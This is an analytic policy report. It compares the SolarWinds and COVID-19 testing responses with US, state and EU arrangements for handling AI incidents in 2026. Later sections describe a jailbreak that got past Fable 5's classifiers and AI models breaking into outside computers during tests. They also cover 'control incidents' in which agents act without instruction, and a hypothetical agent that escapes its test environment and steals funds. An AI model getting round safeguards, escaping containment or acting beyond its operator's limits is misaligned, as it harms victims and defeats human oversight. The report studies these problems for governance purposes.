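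## Cyberattacks and COVID-19: does naming a lead agency in advance work?

In the egg and meningitis cases, officials lost time because each body thought another was dealing with the danger. A plan that names the lead agencies before a crisis should prevent this. In 2020 the United States had such plans for cyberattacks and pandemics. The cyber plan helped agencies respond quickly when they learned that Russian hackers were inside federal networks, but it did not provide a leader for the long clean-up. The pandemic plans put the health secretary in charge, yet for about three weeks in February most public laboratories could not test for COVID-19, because their kits were faulty and a federal rule kept them from using their own tests.

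### How the cyber plan divides the work

In July 2016, President Obama issued *Presidential Policy Directive* 41 (2016), which assigns different leads to help the victim of a cyber incident, pursue the culprit and warn others. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan followed that December. Together they are the closest American model for an AI incident, which could also require officials to do all three within hours.

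| Job | Lead | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the victim ("asset response") | CISA | Technical help, finding others at risk, advice on repairs |
| Pursuing the attacker ("threat response") | FBI | Gathering evidence, identifying the attacker, disrupting the attack |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combining intelligence and finding what is missing |
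| Keeping the victim running | The victim | Continuing operations, informing customers, meeting legal duties |

These jobs can conflict. Investigators want an infected computer left as it is, while technicians want to clean it. With a separate lead agency for each job, each can argue for its own side, but neither can overrule the other.

The full arrangement applies to a "significant cyber incident", one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public confidence, or public health and safety. Officials grade incidents from 0 to 5, and level 3 or above counts as significant. The three lead agencies then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group with any other agencies they need. The group must form if an attack hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. White House committees can also order it to form, as can any two of the agencies that regularly take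 part in cyber policy, so one reluctant agency cannot stop the others from meeting.

The group has little power of its own. Each agency keeps control of its staff and equipment, and the directive does not change anyone's legal authority. Disputes between agencies go to the Cyber Response Group, a White House policy committee, and then to the National Security Council. The arrangement combines two of the tools that Freeman and Rossi describe, agreement in advance and White House direction.

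CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024) would keep this structure and start using parts of it at level 2. It covers only the cyber side of an incident. If hackers blacked out a city, officials would manage the effects on people and buildings through a separate coordination group under an older directive. CISA released the draft on 16 December 2024 and then extended the comment deadline to 14 February 2025, by which time a new administration had taken office. In August 2025, CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* still offered only the draft and the 2016 plan.

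### SolarWinds, December 2020

Many federal agencies managed their networks with Orion, a program sold by the Texas company SolarWinds. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in Orion updates sent out between March and June 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received it. The hackers went further into the networks of fewer than 100 customers, including nine federal agencies, in search of secrets, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022).

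Justice Department staff noticed strange traffic from a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020. The department acknowledged in 2023 that it had told CISA at the time, but nobody found the back door then. Just before Thanksgiving, Kevin Mandia, who ran the security firm FireEye, told the National Security Agency (NSA) that a foreign government had apparently broken into his company, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). His warning helped the NSA find the flaw in Orion.

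On 13 December, FireEye publicly described the back door. The same day, CISA's *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* (2020) ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion by noon the next day. The order also dealt with the conflict between investigators and technicians. Agencies that could copy a machine's memory had to take the machine off the network but leave it on, and the others had to switch it off.

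The White House invoked Directive 41 on 15 December, according to Route Fifty's *What We Know About the SolarWinds Breach* (2020). The next day the three lead agencies announced their coordination group in a joint statement, reprinted in Marañon's *Joint Intelligence Community Statement on the SolarWinds Orion Cyber Incident* (2020).

The formula for jurisdictional delay gives zero. Directive 41 had settled the roles four years earlier, and CISA acted on the day the danger became clear. But CISA issued its order three days before the coordination group existed. It could move that fast because a statute lets it give civilian agencies binding instructions in an emergency without asking the FBI or the intelligence agencies. It could only advise the private companies that used Orion.

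The same thing happened again within three months, when Microsoft disclosed in March 2021 that hackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software. CISA issued an emergency directive on 3 March, and a second coordination group first met on 16 March. In both cases the first protective action came from the use of legal power, and the plan helped mainly by keeping anyone from contesting that action.

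### The search for a leader

Finding out what the hackers had taken and getting them out took much longer. In a letter released on 9 February 2021, eight weeks after the group formed, the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman, Mark Warner, and its senior Republican, Marco Rubio, urged the agencies to "name and empower a clear leader" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2021). They called the response disjointed and warned that tasks outside each agency's central role would probably be missed (The Washington Times, 2021). The next day the White House confirmed that Anne Neuberger, formerly the NSA's cybersecurity director, would lead the response (Senate Intelligence Committee, *SSCI Chair & Vice Chair Statement on Anne Neuberger*, 2021).

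The plan had once provided for somebody close to that role. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) made the president's cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", chair of the Cyber Response Group. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. When the hack came to light, the three agencies still had their roles, but nobody held the title of coordinator, the official who was supposed to settle their disputes. The change of president on 20 January 2021 also interrupted the response, so the missing post does not fully explain the eight weeks.

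GAO's audit gives some support to both the plan and its critics. Officials from three of the four agencies in the coordination groups said regular meetings, daily at first, had helped them share information. Officials from two of the four said sharing was still slow, because police, companies and intelligence agencies worked under different secrecy rules and had no common channel apart from email.

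Most of the other problems had nothing to do with who was in charge. Twelve of the 24 largest federal agencies told GAO what lessons they had drawn. Eight of the twelve said gaps in their network records had prevented them from responding quickly, and five said they lacked the right tools. The hackers had been inside for months, but some agencies had kept records for 90 or 180 days and others had kept none, so a more powerful leader in December could not have recovered the missing records.

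Neuberger's appointment may have helped, but nobody measured its effect. Both groups stood down on 19 April 2021, and the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) attributed this to increased patching and fewer victims. Several agencies were still removing the hackers that summer.

The government also did little to review the case publicly. The annex to Directive 41 requires a report within 30 days after a coordination group ends. The White House reviewed SolarWinds but did not publish the result, and officials told GAO that there would be no formal review of the Exchange attack. In May 2021 President Biden ordered a new Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with SolarWinds. The board examined other incidents instead, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

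### Three leads in seven weeks

The federal government had prepared for a pandemic too. A 2006 law puts the health secretary in charge of the federal medical response to an emergency, and later plans gave FEMA a supporting role. In 2019 the health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which 19 federal agencies and 12 states responded to a simulated flu pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October found participants were confused about which federal agency was responsible for what.

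Three months later, on 29 January 2020, the White House announced a coronavirus task force under Alex Azar, the health secretary. On 26 February President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge. The lead changed a second time on 19 March, 50 days after the task force was announced, when FEMA took over day-to-day leadership of the federal response, although the health department kept its medical duties.

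Critics had plenty of evidence of confusion. *The Trump Administration's Pandemic Response is Structured to Fail*, a 2020 opinion essay from the Center for Progressive Reform, identifies Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, as a fourth source of authority who ran a parallel effort. It criticizes duplicated data collection, conflicting instructions to hospitals, and states bidding against each other for ventilators. The essay argues that overlapping authority could have protected the public if one leader failed to act, but that in practice it produced only waste.

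These complaints mostly concern March and later. The worst failure of February happened under a single leader. Azar was in charge for almost the whole month, and his department contained every federal agency involved in testing.

### The testing delay of February 2020

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January, which allowed laboratories anywhere to design a test. The CDC made its own and at first tested every American sample in Atlanta. It needed the FDA's permission to send state and city laboratories a kit so they could take over the testing.

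The permission came as an emergency use authorisation, which lets the FDA clear a product on limited evidence once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it. Azar made that declaration on 4 February, but it also slowed testing. Normally, a certified hospital or university laboratory could design a test and use it on its own patients. The FDA claimed authority over these tests but rarely enforced it. In a declared emergency, the FDA expected each laboratory to get an authorisation before using its test.

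| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | The FDA authorises the CDC's test |
| About 5 February | The CDC begins to ship kits |
| 8 February | Laboratories begin to report that the kit doesn't work |
| 12 February | The CDC announces the fault and promises new parts |
| 24 February | The public laboratories' association asks the FDA to let its members use their own tests |
| 26 February | Federal officials let laboratories use the kit without the faulty part |
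| 29 February | The FDA lets certified laboratories use their own tests and apply for authorisation within 15 business days |
| 16 March | The FDA lets states authorise tests by laboratories within their borders |

The kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genes. In most laboratories, the test for the third gave a positive signal even when the sample was pure water. CDC scientists later found that one part of the kit was contaminated and that the chemicals in another reacted with each other. In 2023 the health department's inspector general blamed weak quality controls at the CDC.

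All but a few public laboratories had to keep sending samples to the CDC in Atlanta. By 26 February the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people, not counting travellers the government flew home. South Korea had tested more than 50,000.

Other American laboratories could have helped. Virologists at the University of Washington had built a test, but the FDA wanted their application on paper as well as electronically, and then more evidence that the test would not react to related viruses. Another Seattle team was already collecting nasal swabs for a flu study and asked to check them for the new virus. The CDC referred the team to the FDA, which could not approve the team's test because the laboratory lacked a certificate from the agency that runs Medicare. The team began testing without permission on 25 February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled abroad.

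Counting from the CDC's public announcement of the problem on 12 February, laboratories waited 14 days for the first remedy and 17 for permission to use their own tests. The University of Washington began testing patients within two days of the FDA relaxing its rule on 29 February.

### Wasted overlap or one strict rule?

The country had dozens of laboratories able to do the same job, which is the kind of redundancy that Landau recommended. If only ten of them had tried to build a test, each with an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all ten failed would have been about one in a thousand. On this reading, the government wasted that redundancy by depending on one kit.

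The delay can also be blamed on the FDA's rule. Nobody disputed that the CDC should make a test or that the FDA should authorise it, so the formula for jurisdictional delay gives zero here too. But the three questions from the battery example have the same answers here as in a turf dispute: certified laboratories could have acted if the FDA's rule had not existed, they waited for the agency's consent, and at least one acted within days of getting it. The formula misses the delay because a duty to ask permission can hold up a response even when nobody disputes jurisdiction.

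These explanations are compatible, because the rule made the other laboratories useless. It was a shared cause, in the terms of the earlier arithmetic, that could disable all of them at once. The explanations suggest different remedies, though. People who blame wasted overlap tend to want one person with clear authority over everyone, but Azar already had authority over the CDC, the FDA and the Medicare agency, and the delay happened anyway. Letting certified laboratories test while they waited for approval was a narrower change, and it worked.

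The FDA had reason to be strict, because people whose infections a test misses go home and infect others. When the agency later reviewed the first 125 applications from laboratories, it found design or validation problems in 82. In March it let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation, and so many poor ones appeared that it reversed the policy in May. But many of the faulty laboratory tests could be corrected, and in February the alternative to using laboratory tests was almost no testing.

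Strict approval was not the whole problem. South Korea also required emergency authorisation, under a system it built after the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Its officials met more than 20 companies on 27 January and urged them to develop tests. They approved the first on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's test, and more approvals soon followed. The American rule did so much damage because the only authorised test failed and nobody had prepared a fallback.

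Removing the rule earlier would have left other limits on testing in place. Until 27 February the CDC generally limited testing to people who had travelled to China or had been in contact with a known case. A Californian patient waited days for a test because she met neither condition, and on 26 February she became the first confirmed American case without a known source. In March, laboratories also ran short of swabs and chemicals. Nobody can say with confidence how many infections an earlier start to testing would have prevented.

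Pence took charge three days before the FDA relaxed its rule, so his appointment may have sped up the change. But the laboratories' letter and the Californian case came the same week, and either could have forced the change. The move to FEMA came almost three weeks after the FDA relaxed the rule, so it can't have contributed.

### When a plan helps

A plan needs a trigger that officials agree on, and they need to know what else the trigger will set off. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports that in the agency's national exercise that April, CISA and its partners rated a simulated attack "high", while the White House policy group thought "severe" more realistic. The disagreement did little harm because either rating was above the threshold for a coordination group. The COVID-19 emergency declaration of February 2020 was a clear, undisputed trigger, but it also tightened the rules for the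 laboratories the country needed for testing.

People also have to practise using the plan. The 2024 exercise involved more than 2,200 participants and 35 federal agencies over three days, yet its report concluded that the coordination arrangements were "not well understood". Some agencies had too few staff available to help rate the attack. Most of the agencies responsible for particular industries, such as food, lacked the knowledge and resources to coordinate a technical response. The exercise ended before the coordination group was fully working, so the participants never practised the stage at which the SolarWinds response had run into trouble.

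An exercise helps only if somebody fixes the problems it reveals. Crimson Contagion had revealed the confusion between the health department and FEMA months before the pandemic. Practising for one kind of emergency also may not prepare people for another. In May 2026 CISA learned that a contractor had left dozens of its passwords and access keys on a public website for almost six months (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident* reports that CISA admitted it had no playbook for such a leak and had to write one during the response. CISA's review of a cyber breach at another federal agency found that an outdated, untested plan had delayed help from outside experts, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*. Training also takes staff, and CISA is "still recovering from major workforce cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises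 proactive defense in new strategic plan*).

Finally, someone must have the power to settle disputes and must hear about them in time. In the SolarWinds case, the White House had abolished the post that held this power. In the testing case, Azar had the power, but more than two weeks passed between the first reports of faulty kits and the laboratories' formal request for an exception. An automatic fallback would not have depended on anyone raising the problem. If the FDA's authorisation of 4 February had let certified laboratories use their own tests whenever the official kit had been unusable for a week, they could have started testing on 15 February, two weeks before the FDA gave permission.

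## Who can act on an AI incident at the end of 2026

CISA had statutory power to order federal agencies to disconnect Orion, but no federal agency has comparable statutory power over a company whose AI system is causing harm. Federal bodies can test models when developers agree, and they can investigate when someone appears to have broken a law. The clearest legal duties to report an AI incident are in California and European Union law, and New York's reporting duties will take effect on 1 January 2027.

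### The order of June 2026

President Trump set out the main federal arrangement in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order makes the Treasury, CISA and the NSA (which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks) jointly responsible for the secure release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three agencies must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

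They had until 1 August to finish a classified way of measuring a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model crosses the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

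The threshold measures only cyber ability, so the framework would not cover a model that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking. The framework also deals with the weeks before release, so it offers little help with a model that passes the government's tests and causes harm six months later. The order does not require anyone to report an incident, and it gives no one the power to halt a model.

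Trump also specified that the section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing them. Congress could still create a licence, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already hold by statute. An agency that wanted to hold back a model would need authority from outside that section.

The order assigns some tasks clearly. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the others, and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. But the three bodies share the framework, with no lead and no named official to settle disagreements. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that a volunteer could do little, because the NSA has no police powers at home, the Treasury's compulsory powers mostly concern money, and CISA's binding directives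 reach only civilian federal agencies.

### Commerce and its testing centre

Commerce had only a consulting role in the June order, but by October it was running the government's voluntary model reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put their top models through them, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The department's experts work at CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and federal documents have used it since the autumn.) CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. CAISSI can examine a model only if the developer hands it over.

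CAISSI is also small and unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

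Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

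A direct line to the White House could save time in an emergency, because somebody there can call several agency heads at once. But hospitals and state officials would learn nothing from test results that CAISI kept to itself. An informal arrangement also leaves CAISI's staff unsure whose instructions to follow when the Commerce Department and the White House disagree.

### The task force and the absence of CISA

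On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, civil society groups and the operators of critical infrastructure, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. It has 120 days to do its work, so it would finish around the beginning of February 2027.

Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, is one of the group's co-chairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's new "AI czar", is supposed to keep the group working together. As chairman of the SEC, Clayton helped warn the Senate about crypto exchanges in 2018.

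Curi describes rival camps within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that regulation might end up divided among federal agencies, though he thought it was too early to know what the group would recommend.

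Dividing the rules by industry would suit a bank's lending software or a hospital's diagnostic tool, which already have regulators. A general-purpose model that went wrong in both a bank and a hospital would still have no regulator of its own. Kupor also argued that detailed legislation could soon be out of date. That is a fair objection to fixed technical standards, but a law naming an agency to receive reports would not become outdated in the same way.

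Kupor and other officials expect the threat of securities lawsuits to make companies police themselves, because outside auditors would report directly to corporate boards and a company that hid a serious problem from investors could face expensive litigation. But the lawsuits would come after the harm, and a board has no duty to warn the public within hours.

CISA was missing from the public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), Geller quoted experts who thought the group could stumble without CISA, the agency that works with infrastructure operators on security. Its absence from announcements does not prove that the White House excluded it. CISA has a joint lead under the June order and helped write the guidance on AI incidents that came out two weeks after the task force.

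CISA has less to contribute than it once did. Its staff fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 3,400 to 2,400, and it still had an acting chief in November 2026. That month the acting chief told senior leaders to apply a new set of priorities to every decision, according to Geller's *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (2026). DiMolfetta's *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (2026) describes staff guidance that lists what senior officials need to know, including how far CISA itself can respond.

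### Whom a developer should tell

NIST's slides from a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish two ways officials might learn of an incident. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body. The federal government relies on information sharing for most AI incidents.

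Its most specific request came in October, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent hijacked by a hacker's hidden instructions does not count, because somebody instructed it. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

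A control incident also need not be a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its data. In a control incident, the AI system causes the trouble, and the harm may have nothing to do with hacking. The guidance's examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. An agency that waited for a cyber incident before acting could therefore miss a dangerous control incident.

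The three agencies describe the problem slightly differently when they speak separately. In its own announcement, the NSA (2026) defined control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, and its three examples all concerned computer networks. A company that read only the announcement might not realise that an incident it had contained internally, or one involving machinery, could count as a control incident. Wilson would have expected the NSA to describe a new problem in terms of the work it already does.

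Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All ten are voluntary, so a developer breaks no law by ignoring them. The guidance also calls for each company to write its own criteria for judging severity, and leaves common severity scores for future work. Two companies with the same incident could therefore disagree about whether it was serious. The national cyber plan avoids this problem by using a single scale.

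NIST is still working out who is responsible for what in the private sector. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

Misuse by hackers fits existing arrangements better, because there is an attacker to pursue and a victim to help. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to reach more targets faster, though with familiar methods. The next day the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a programme that aims to "streamline reporting" of intrusions, as Zurier (2026) describes in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. A company could sensibly report to either agency, and would have to choose while dealing with the attack.

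The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 was supposed to make such reports compulsory. It will require companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But the duty begins only when CISA issues a final rule, which was due in October 2025. On 10 November 2026 the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. In the meantime, CISA has added questions about attackers' techniques to its reporting form. Even when the rule takes effect, it would not cover a control incident that harmed no computer system.

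### What the states and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

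The law's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and harm to property alone generally counts only if it exceeds $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that broke into another company and copied its files would often fall outside the law.

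Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The federal government has been trying to displace such laws. An order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. An order cannot override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. In July 2025 the Senate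 voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Supporters of preemption reasonably complain that a company may soon have to judge one event against two state definitions with different deadlines while it is trying to contain the damage. But if the state duties disappeared before a federal one existed, developers would have no general legal duty to tell any American authority about a control incident.

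California's law has a less drastic solution. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rule if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A company that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable without an act of Congress.

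The EU AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. Since 2 August 2025, it has required companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most powerful models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise a first report within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

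The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the main rules on those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Who can investigate, and who can order a halt

| Body | Trigger | Deadline to report | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
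| Commerce (CAISSI) | Developer volunteers a model | None | None over developers |
| CISA | Serious cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company | 72 hours, once the final rule takes effect | Can then subpoena companies that fail to report |
| Justice Department and FBI | Suspected crime | None | Subpoenas, search warrants, arrests |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Suspected unfair or deceptive practice | None | Demands for documents; court injunctions |
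| Commerce (export controls) | Transfer of controlled technology to foreigners | None | Can require a licence, with penalties |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Office | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Can demand documents, test models and restrict or recall them; fines |

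The FBI has the strongest investigative powers in the United States. The June order also told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main computer crime law punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission, and in a control incident, by definition, nobody told the agent to break in. Prosecutors could argue that a company that knew its agent was loose and left it running had intended the result. In the first hours, though, they might have no suspect, and a judge can issue a search warrant only with probable cause to believe that somebody committed a crime.

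The FTC can demand documents without suspecting a crime, as long as it suspects that a company has misled consumers or treated them unfairly. It can also ask a court to stop the practice. In 2023 it obtained a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the technology wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. Rite Aid had begun using the system in 2012, so the case is a better precedent for punishing a company than for responding to an emergency.

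California's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report but has no power under SB 53 to inspect the laboratory that sent it. The AI Office in Brussels can request documents and evaluate the model. If a serious incident began at an American company, the AI Office could therefore have a stronger legal right to the facts than any civilian agency in Washington.

Even fewer agencies can order a halt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of cars with defective driving software, and the FDA can do the same for dangerous medical devices, but neither can withdraw the general-purpose model behind a product. The AI Office can restrict or recall a model, but only in the European market, and the AI Act requires steps such as consultation that were not designed for an emergency lasting hours.

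Export controls are the federal government's fastest tool. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence to send a particular technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals in the United States, and the requirement takes effect at once. Congress wrote this power to keep technology from foreign rivals, so in an AI incident the department could stop a company from sending a model overseas but could not directly order it to stop serving American customers. The shutdown of a model in June 2026 was the first test of how far such powers reach.

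Suppose an AI agent being tested by a Californian developer escapes its test environment, breaks into a payroll company and moves $3 million to accounts it has opened. Nobody is hurt. The developer has no federal duty to report the theft, and California's law probably doesn't apply because the loss is far below $1 billion. If the EU's rules cover the model and the loss counts as serious harm to property, a developer that follows the code has up to 15 days to send its first report.

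The payroll company can call the FBI, which can begin tracing the money without knowing that an AI system took it. Only the developer can switch the agent off at once. An official who learned of the theft could ask the developer to do so but would have no legal order to compel it. The request would still matter, because a developer that then left the agent running would find it much harder to claim that it had not intended the next theft.

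## The first tests: the model shutdown of June 2026 and the test escapes that followed

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw two AI models. About a day earlier, officials had heard of a way round the safeguards on one of them. In July, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, much as the agent in the payroll example did. Some of these break-ins had gone unnoticed for months, and public authorities played little visible part in dealing with them.

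### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations doing defensive security work. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

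*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the warning reached the government. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They told him to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

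| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak; at least five other companies call officials that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposes a licence requirement |
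| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has switched off both models for all users |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks stall |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night to say that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

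### Who checked the claim and who negotiated

An American official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. Nobody has published those tests or said whether they came before the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

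The closest scrutiny came after the shutdown. Commerce led the technical talks through its testing centre, CAISSI (then called CAISI). The NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first fixes inadequate, and after further changes the agency heads gave their approval one by one. Neither Axios nor Anthropic listed CISA among the participating agencies, although the president had made it a joint lead on frontier models ten days earlier.

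Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI had rejected the first fixes. Neither account comes from CAISI itself, and both could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but weak against this one technique.

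Mythos 5 came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that adequate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use it (quoted in Reddie, 2026). The exemption covered a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners at home and abroad.

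### The case for acting within a day

Officials had good reason to hurry, because the public could already use Fable 5 and a later recall could not undo an attack carried out with its help. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials told Politico the letter was a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

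Security agencies were already uneasy. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier Mythos model. The company later added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the quick decision of 12 June may have ended a longer argument inside the government, but nobody has published how long it lasted or who resisted.

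Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If true, that would have been the strongest reason to act quickly, but it was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

### What the critics dispute

Hardly anyone denies that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but people disagree about whether this gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Other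 security experts made a similar point in an open letter.

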